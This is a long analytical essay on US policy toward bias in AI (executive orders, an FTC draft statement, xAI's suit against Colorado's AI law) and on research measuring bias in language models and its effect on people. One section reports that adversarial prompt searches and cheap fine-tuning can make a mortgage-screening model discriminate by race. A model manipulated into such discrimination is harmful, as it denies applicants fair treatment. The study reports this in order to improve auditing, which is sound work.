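President Trump signed the first order on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only language models that give truthful answers and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can help meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt or other documentation. If the vendor breaks these terms and doesn't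 fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The order does not cover private sales, and states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in that market. It could still affect private buyers if a developer finds it easier to build one model for all its customers.

The second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), issued on 11 December 2025, targets state AI laws. It singles out Colorado's 2024 law as one that "may even force AI models to produce false results". It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Cooper and colleagues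 noted that the department had still not published the list in late April 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Colorado's remained law until the state legislature replaced it.

The December order also required a statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish a draft for comment. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft concerns companies that allegedly distort output "toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological agendas". The reasoning is that consumers expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal deceives them. Federal law overrides state law where they conflict, so a state could not require such steering.

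Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), complying with a state law would not excuse a company for steering its model away from accurate outputs. The statement cites Colorado's "recently revised" law as one that might tempt a company to do so. Colorado had by then dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so it is hard to see which outputs the revised law would make a company change. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it will have limited force because, according to the law firm BCLP, a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues.

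The law firm Reed Smith explains that a company can avoid the charge of deception by disclosing clearly, repeatedly and conspicuously what its model prioritises. This weakens the FTC's argument against state laws. A company that adjusted its model to reduce discrimination, and told its customers so, could apparently obey both the state and the FTC, leaving little conflict for federal law to settle. The assumption about what customers want is also doubtful, since an employer who buys a hiring tool presumably wants recommendations that will not get it sued. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that obeying such laws is not deceptive and that the agency has no authority to override them.

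The government's demand for neutrality is a rule about bias. The July 2025 order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out of models, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts. Somebody has to decide whether an answer about unequal pay is ideological or accurate, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about discrimination. Supporters can say that the order also forbids partisan judgements in general, and that the government may choose what it buys. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the purchasing order may well be lawful for the second reason.

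But they think the FTC's proposal is unconstitutional because it would extend the same preferences to private companies. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They warn that a later administration could use the same power against what models write about vaccines or the climate. To be consistent, anyone who defends the free-speech argument would have to oppose both the FTC's proposal and a law against stereotyped stories.

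### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. The company argued that the law applied to Grok because customers can use it to screen résumés or process mortgage applications, and that each violation could cost $20,000.

The complaint relies on four parts of the Constitution. xAI argues that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would violate its right to free speech by compelling it to change Grok's output to suit Colorado's views on race and other subjects. It also argues that the law interfered with trade between states, because it protected any Colorado resident and so could govern work done elsewhere by a company with no office in Colorado. Third, xAI says terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague for a company to know what it had to do. Finally, it contends that the exception for diversity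 violated the guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued only that the law violates equal protection, the ground on which federal civil rights law gives it a right to intervene. The Justice Department (2026) objects to both the law's exception for diversity and its requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparities.

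Its objection to that requirement is serious. If a tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the quickest way to close the gap is to lower the pass mark for women, which treats some men worse because of their sex. Federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or pass marks in this way since 1991. But a company can also look for a criterion that disadvantages women and has little to do with the job, such as an unbroken employment record, and drop it for everyone. Colorado's law required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, which did not oblige a company to equalise results whatever that took.

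On 27 April the court suspended enforcement with the agreement of all sides. Its order covers the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. Weiser may not open an investigation into any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Cooper and colleagues say the pause protects only xAI, but the order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court record contains no such limit.

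Colorado published draft rules in August. At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked Weiser to revisit them, partly because they thought companies had too little time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). By mid-November the court record showed no request for an injunction and no ruling. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may have to wait months before enforcing it.

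xAI's earlier requests for injunctions offer little guidance. A federal court refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed. In Minnesota, where xAI challenged a ban on tools that make fake nude images, the judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The replacement law removed the duty at the centre of xAI's complaint, but the court has allowed the company to amend its complaint. xAI could still argue that the remaining duty to document a model's known risks compels it to speak. That case would be narrower, about whether a state may require a developer to tell customers what it knows about those risks. If xAI won, rejected applicants would find existing discrimination law harder to use.

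## How biased current models are, and whether tests before release can show it

A rule that delays a model's release until its bias is acceptable requires a way to test whether it is. Existing tests can detect open prejudice, compare two versions of a model and measure how a model treats applicants for a particular job. They cannot show that a general-purpose model is fair in all its uses, because a small change in the task can reduce a bias, increase it or reverse it.

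Recent models express little open prejudice on standard tests. In hiring experiments, most models released since 2024 treat applicants almost equally or slightly favour women and Black applicants. Stereotypes have persisted more in the stories models write and in the roles they suggest for people.

### Overt and covert bias

A model shows overt bias when it gives a prejudiced answer to a direct question about a group. It shows covert bias when nobody has mentioned the group but it responds with prejudice to a sign of membership, such as a dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated the difference in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American Language and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The models assigned speakers of African American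 Language less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. When asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions.

Those models are no longer current, and neither are the eight that Bai, Wang and colleagues tested in late 2023 and early 2024. But *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model can pass one kind of bias test and fail another. GPT-4 did very well on the usual tests. In the question-answering test with the two men at the courthouse, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked information. It also wrote about different groups in similar tones and overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

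Bai and colleagues then adapted a psychological test that measures how closely people associate two ideas. They gave each model a list of words and two labels, and told it to write one label after each word. Suppose the labels are Julia and Ben, and the list has eight words about weddings and eight about offices. The bias score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings, plus the share of Ben's that concern offices, minus 1. If the model gives Julia six wedding words and two office words, and Ben the reverse, the score is 6/8 + 6/8 − 1, or 0.5. An even split scores 0 and a complete separation scores 1. In one trial with the labels "white" and "black", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

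In a companion test of decisions, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job. Across the eight models, each test found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models had stronger word associations, but their decisions were no more biased than those of smaller models.

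These tests may exaggerate how often the bias would affect ordinary users. The word test requires a label after every word, so a model cannot answer that "agony" has nothing to do with race. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision questions are less realistic because they closely follow the word lists. Still, GPT-4 split the labels unevenly, whereas a model without the stereotype would have split them roughly evenly.

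The same gap persists in newer models, which can pass the question-answering test almost perfectly and still write stereotyped stories, as the story experiment described earlier found. A test that almost every leading model passes can catch a serious lapse, but it is nearly useless for deciding which of two good models is less biased or whether six more months of work have improved one of them.

### Why hiring studies disagree

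*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent comparison of hiring decisions, found that the direction of bias had changed. The researchers tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. For each advertisement they wrote four pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair were identical except for the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and of white Americans in the other. The model saw one application at a time and answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

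GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of white names. It also favoured men by 1.92 points.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no significant racial difference. Most of the 13 also favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or sex.

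A small average gap between groups can hide a lot of unequal treatment. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some names helped white applicants and others helped Black ones. That doesn't help an applicant who loses an interview because of her name, so audits should report how often changing the name changed the answer, as well as the difference between groups.

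The near-zero gaps were also measured with short, uniform instructions that left out the kind of company details that brought out bias in the earlier hiring experiments. Gao and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, although many employers would leave it on. Their result is good evidence that the crude bias of 2023 has gone from this task, but weaker evidence about how GPT-5.4 mini behaves in a particular company's software.

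Other research has found the same reversal. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found moderate differences by race and sex when only the signs of an applicant's identity changed. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes research by Prasanna Tambe, one of the paper's four authors, on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women and people from racial minorities slightly above white men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers reworded the instructions or gave the models only the résumés, without the interview transcripts.

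Tambe's team also calculated impact ratios, the measure New York City requires, and found them too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Matched pairs worked better because the two applicants in each pair differed only in name, so differences in experience could not hide the name's effect.

The preference for women was larger when models had to choose between two people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was an advantage, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant. Each pair of documents went to the model twice, with the sexes swapped, so differences in their quality could not favour either sex. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of almost 24,000 decisions. In situations where being chosen was a disadvantage,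 such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time. Ethnicity made very little difference, and none when the documents signalled it only through names.

These percentages give men an impact ratio of 43.6/56.4, or 0.77, in the favourable situations, just below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8. The order of the documents had a slightly larger effect: the candidate who came first won 57.2% of the time, which gives the second candidate a ratio of 0.75. An employer can remove that effect by running every comparison in both orders. The employer can also hide the applicants' sex, but deleting the field that stated it reduced the women's share only to 54.1%, because their first names remained.

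Some recent studies still find familiar stereotypes. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) asked models to choose members of a software team and assign their tasks. The models treated people with equivalent credentials differently according to their pronouns and nationality, and assigned tasks in ways that reinforced stereotypes about who does which kind of work.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Some of the disagreement reflects the age of the models, since most of the results that favour white applicants or men came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tasks also differed, as Rozado asked which person was better, whereas Bai and colleagues asked which person suited which role. A model can pick women more often as the stronger candidate and still suggest that the woman run the wedding workshop. A developer that tested only whether women scored lower would conclude that such a model treats women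 well.

It is uncertain why the direction changed. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training first pushed models past equality and then brought some of them back towards it, and Knowledge at Wharton also suggests possible overcorrection. This is plausible, but neither study compared the same model before and after such training. Rozado adds that the preference could begin in pre-training if the text contains more favourable writing about some groups. The cause matters to a developer that wants to fix the problem, but an applicant who loses an interview because of his sex has the same complaint whatever the cause.

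### One applicant at a time, or two together

Asking a model to choose between people reveals small preferences that don't show when it judges each person separately. Suppose a model scores Claire 7.9 and Martin 7.8 only because of their names. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 7, both get an interview, and a tester who counts interviews finds no bias. But if the employer asks the model which of the two is better, it picks Claire every time.

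Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 stereotyped much more when it had to send one student to science and one to the humanities than when it was asked about each subject separately. When asked separately whether a female student should study each subject, it answered yes 91% of the time for science and 100% for the humanities. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models chose women's résumés more often in direct comparisons but rated men and women about equally when they read one résumé at a time.

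A fair test therefore has to match the way an employer uses the model. An employer with 40 applicants for one job has to compare them, so even if the software scores each applicant separately, somebody then ranks the scores. The usual bias measures ignore that ranking. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) checked whether these measures still predict who gets selected.

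A model might give four women a score of 7 each and four men scores of 8, 8, 8 and 4. Both groups average 7, so the average gap is zero, but an employer that interviews the top three will interview only men. The rank-biserial correlation would reveal this difference. It is the share of all man-woman pairs in which the man scores higher, minus the share in which the woman does. Here the man scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and the woman in 4, so the correlation is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

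Cyberey and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten open-weight models that screened résumés or graded essays. They simulated many rounds of selection and measured how closely each bias score tracked the actual gap between groups. A correlation of 1 means the score predicted the gap perfectly, and 0 means it was no help in predicting the gap.

| Bias measure | Correlation with the selection gap, résumés | Correlation with the selection gap, essays |
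|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Difference between the two groups' spread of scores (earth mover's distance) | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The common measures worked fairly well for essays, whose scores were spread more evenly. They were almost useless for résumés, and when Cyberey and colleagues used them to rank the models by fairness, more biased models often ranked above less biased ones. A regulator that set a threshold on the average gap could therefore approve the more biased of two hiring models. The ten models were small or old, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose users select from the top of a list.

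A company that sells hiring software can solve this problem in practice, because it knows roughly how its customers choose applicants and can test the whole procedure. A developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will interview three people or 30, and the same scores can be harmless in one case and unfair in the other.

### Equal mortgage decisions with unequal internals

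A model may also treat groups equally in a test but retain internal differences that could show up in other circumstances. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for such differences in mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft that gives their own views, not those of their employer, the Bank of England. They created 1,500 pairs of applications with the same income, credit score and loan, changing only the name.

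Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, passed by any ordinary standard. It approved 27.27% of the white-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. It gave the two applicants different answers in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

A language model processes a request in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the numbers for each white-named application from those for its Black-named counterpart and averaged the results. The difference was close to zero at the start, grew through almost the whole model, and then nearly vanished in the final layer. In the layers where they checked, it was about 1% of the whole signal.

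To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's middle layers while the model considered white-named applicants it had previously approved. Nearly all of the 32 approvals became rejections. Adding the difference between two white names, or between two Black names, had much less effect. Applying the original difference in the opposite direction rarely turned a Black-named applicant's rejection into an approval. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the strongest effect was on Black-named applicants, and in a third, Llama 3.1, the intervention did not reliably reverse decisions.

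This part of the study shows that the model can use information about race, but not whether it would do so in practice, since no bank would amplify an internal signal 40 times. The study's other experiments are closer to real use. The researchers had a second model search for instructions that would disadvantage Black-named applicants without openly asking for that. The four searches produced approval-rate gaps of roughly 2 to 28 percentage points. Brief additional training costing less than a dollar also created a strong bias.

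These were deliberate attempts to make the model discriminate, so they do not measure how often a bank would cause discrimination by accident. But they show that a model approved before release could still be made to discriminate afterwards, because a bank writes its own instructions and anyone who downloads open weights can retrain the model. Tripathy and Buckmann propose testing the model's internals as well as its outputs, which would help an auditor judge how easily a bias might return. To test the internals of a hosted model, an outside auditor would need the provider's cooperation.

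### Biases that develop during use

A model can also form a bias after release that was in neither its training text nor its instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game in which the model hires people for an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, the model fills one job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, by choosing from four applicants from four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). It is then told whether the person succeeded. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

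If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model tends to choose a Tufa for the next medical job, and so gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes and measured how concentrated each group was in particular classes. Their index is 0 if a group's jobs are spread evenly over the classes and 2 if they all fall in one. Fair random choices scored 0.25, because chance usually leaves 40 hires slightly uneven. People who played the game scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, scored 1.83.

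Newer and larger models sorted the groups into different jobs more strongly than older and smaller models in the same families, the opposite of the trend on question-answering tests. Different groups got the good jobs in different games, so the invented names could not explain the result. The models had learned the bias from a few chance successes.

The models did nothing wrong by the rules of the game, though. They had to maximise successful hires, and because every candidate had a 90% chance of success, giving every medical job to a Tufa did not lower the expected number of successes. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models tried more alternatives and generally sorted the groups into separate jobs less. Raising the randomness of the models' answers had little effect. Telling the model that diversity was also part of its goal worked most reliably, but this requires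 somebody to decide in advance how much diversity the employer wants.

The experiment matters for agents that remember earlier decisions and handle a company's hiring for months. A matched-pair test, which opens a fresh session for each résumé, would find nothing wrong with such an agent on its first day. A developer could run the hiring game before release, but a real company would provide different feedback, and its first few hires might by chance favour any group.

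Experience also affects bias when the models themselves belong to the groups. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight AI agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. The group label produced a median bias of about 6 points towards an agent's own group when the agent had to give ten points away, and about 2 when it could keep points for itself. The effect of earlier rounds grew as the agents gained experience, reaching between 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of 15 models. A short test could therefore have overstated the bias by not letting agents keep points, or understated it by stopping too early.

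Tests may also miss biases that their designers didn't expect. Pan, Raj and Zhu, in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, point out that most tests rely on a list of associations their designers already suspected, and propose extracting associations from what the model writes. *From Single to Societal* (2025) gave AI agents identities and had them work together. The agents treated men and white people as less trustworthy, a bias that a test checking only for distrust of minorities would have missed.

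### Combining many tests into one score

If no single test is enough, a developer could run many and combine the results. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight models with 12 sets of test questions. The researchers gave medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of 3, because biased decisions there can do severe and irreversible damage. Education, translation and recommendations got 2, and news summaries and general chat got 1. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means fairer.

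The paper's main example is GPT-4.1, whose published score falls from 60.3 without weights to 47.5 with them, moving it from second place to fifth. But a plain average of the paper's 12 test scores gives GPT-4.1 only 48.6, so the weights do not explain the fall. The table shows this average for the five highest-scoring models.

| Model | Published score without weights | Plain average of the 12 test scores | Published score with weights |
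|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.5 |

Mekky and colleagues must have calculated the unweighted scores by some method other than a plain average. Compared with a plain average, weighting changed GPT-4.1's score by about one point and only swapped second and third place among these five models. It had little effect because half of the 12 tests already came from the most serious areas.

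The individual results are more useful than the total score because a hospital can use the medical results and ignore the film recommendations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 out of 1 for film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental-health tests. Claude 4 scored 0.81 on one medical test and 0.28 on legal cases, where a Llama model with only one billion parameters scored 0.75. A weak model can look fair if it serves every group equally badly, so a hospital also needs to know how accurate each model is.

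Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights is also a moral judgement, and note that translation would belong in the most serious group if a doctor relied on it. A regulator that based release on one combined score would have to make such judgements for every possible use at once. It could also approve a model that was excellent at recommending films but unsafe for psychiatric patients.

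*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how decisions during development affect fairness in use. It recommends that developers study this and say whom their models serve, and that the companies that build products run their own tests. On this view, a developer's test is one of several, and the most informative tests come later, when the model's purpose is known.

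### What developers report about bias

Developers already publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a section on bias and integrity that covers political even-handedness, the question-answering test known as BBQ, and election integrity. Only BBQ directly concerns groups such as races or sexes, and GPT-4 had already scored very well on it years earlier. According to the card's summary, results on the wider set of safety tests, which includes bias, were mixed compared with the previous model.

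OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, opens with the seven safety points about the launch that the company considers most important. They include cyberattacks, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and the difficulty of monitoring its reasoning. Social bias is not among them, which suggests that OpenAI gave it lower priority but does not mean that the company skipped bias tests.

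Both companies have tested separately for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether six models engaged equally well with opposing views. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI ran 500 prompts on GPT-5 for a similar purpose and acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. Such tests provide little evidence about social bias, because a chatbot could present both sides of an immigration debate evenly and still give worse career advice to immigrants.

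System cards would be more useful for judging bias if they reported tests that leading models do not already pass. A developer could, for example, publish matched-pair results for several common jobs, with applicants assessed both alone and in pairs, and report how many answers changed when the name changed. Outsiders could then check the figures on a hosted model without seeing its internals. The results would not settle whether the model was fair enough to release, but they would give people a shared set of figures to discuss.

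### One answer in a thousand

Even a low rate of bias produces a large number of biased answers when enough people use a model. If one answer in 1,000 contains a stereotype, a billion answers contain a million stereotypes:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000,000

The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on which requests were used to measure the rate. Testers usually ask about people, while users also ask for recipes and computer code. Suppose the rate of one in 1,000 applies only to requests about people, and these make up 2% of the total. A billion answers would then contain 20,000 stereotypes.

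Small tests, like small samples of conversations, can miss a rare fault. A developer would need about 3,000 answers with no stereotypes to be reasonably confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains one. A developer can easily run a test of that size, but the result is reliable only if the questions resemble real use and somebody can reliably recognise a stereotype.

Some biases cannot be measured as a rate per answer. The surplus of female administrators in the story experiment appears only across many stories, so nobody could say which of a billion answers to count as biased. In the total of a million biased answers, a tired joke also counts the same as a rejected mortgage application, and the total does not show whether those answers affect many groups or mainly one.

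A limit on the rate would not limit the total either. If a developer halves the rate while use of the model triples, the number of stereotyped answers rises from, say, 1 million to 1.5 million. The number of other answers at least triples, and many of those will help someone, so the larger total does not by itself show that the model has become more harmful. Harm also depends on whether the stereotypes change how readers think or act, which counting answers cannot measure.

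## Whether biased output changes what people believe and decide

The argument from scale depends on biased output changing the people who see it. A stereotype in a chatbot's story may insult the people it describes, but it affects how others treat them only if a reader accepts it and later acts on it. Nobody knows how often either happens. If, for example, a million people each read a stereotyped answer, one in ten of them became slightly more prejudiced, and one in a hundred of those later made an unfair decision as a result, the answers would cause 1,000 unfair decisions.

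In experiments, people readily follow biased advice while they can see it, and they often keep some of the bias for the rest of the session. Researchers know much less about whether any of it remains a week later.

### Learning a bias from a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 people. The first task had right answers and did not involve social groups. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

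The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a model can find few other patterns in its training data, it predicts better by favouring the more common answer. When it was trained on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the model gave that answer every time.

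Fifty new people did the task alongside the biased model. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave each first answer before seeing the model's answer on that trial, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

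Participants were also more likely to change their answer when the opposing answer was labelled as an AI's. They changed it in 33% of disagreements with the model and 11% of disagreements with another person. The rate was 32% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, and 17% when they presented the model's answers as a person's.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

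### Pictures, traits and stereotypes

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

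A rise of about six points is large for pictures that people saw for a second and a half at a time. But the researchers told participants beforehand that they would see AI-generated pictures of financial managers, and repeated the original question afterwards. Some people may have reported what the pictures showed without changing their own view of the profession.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online images show women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. They tested how such images affect people in an experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples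 and guitars.

People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an age 5.5 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload. People in the control group already gave ages 2.2 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of their effect.

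In the part of the paper on language models, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. When it scored résumés, it rated older men highest. This part of the paper had no human participants, so it is evidence of bias in a 2024 model but not of any effect on people who read its résumés.

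*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* comes closer to testing the effect of stereotyped text. Participants chose personality traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with AI suggestions. In one of the three experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the suggestions as short character descriptions. In all three, people stereotyped more when the suggestions reinforced gender stereotypes, and the effect reversed when the suggestions challenged them. However, the researchers designed the suggestions to be strongly stereotyped or strongly counter-stereotyped, and ordinary chatbot output is more mixed.

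### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant may influence people more than a picture does, because people build their own sentences around its suggestions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

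Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their design. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and some first read the same arguments as a list. In the other, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded this second group's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved.

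People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. That is roughly the shift if everyone in a group started at 3, for "not sure", and half of them moved to 4. The suggestions had more effect than the list of arguments, so new information cannot explain the whole shift. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the assistant's view. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

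The experiments do not establish why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and extending the ideas it offered, which fits the second explanation.

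These studies concern opinions about policy, and a person's view of fracking may be easier to change than her view of an ethnic group. The researchers also told the assistants which side to take. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, told the university that bias deliberately built into such tools was "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American. The Cornell results are good evidence about deliberate bias, but weaker evidence about a model that has picked up stereotypes from its training text and expresses them only occasionally.

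### When a recruiter sees a biased recommendation

A person can act on a biased recommendation without believing the stereotype behind it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 members of the American public to judge applicants for 16 occupations in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so participants who avoided that applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

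The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control the bias. For "moderate" bias, they copied or reversed the preferences of three real language models that rank résumés. Under "severe" bias, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendation | How often participants chose more white applicants |
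|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| No racial preference | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices closely matched the AI's recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. The 90% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract came from severe bias, but 75% is a better guide to the systems the researchers copied. Even 75% may be too high for current models. The simulated AI recommended white applicants for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, whereas the racial gaps in the recent hiring experiments described earlier were no more than about three percentage points. But the two measures are not directly comparable, because choosing only the top of a ranking magnifies small preferences.

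The design also made it easy to follow the AI's recommendation, because someone who sees no difference between four good applicants loses nothing by accepting it. A recruiter would presumably resist more if the AI preferred a plainly weaker candidate. But real shortlists contain many close calls, and a name is most likely to decide the outcome in those cases.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagreed about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Their own participants reproduced almost all of it, whichever group it favored. A company that uses a model with a slight preference for women should therefore expect its recruiters to show the same preference.

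### Whether the effect lasts

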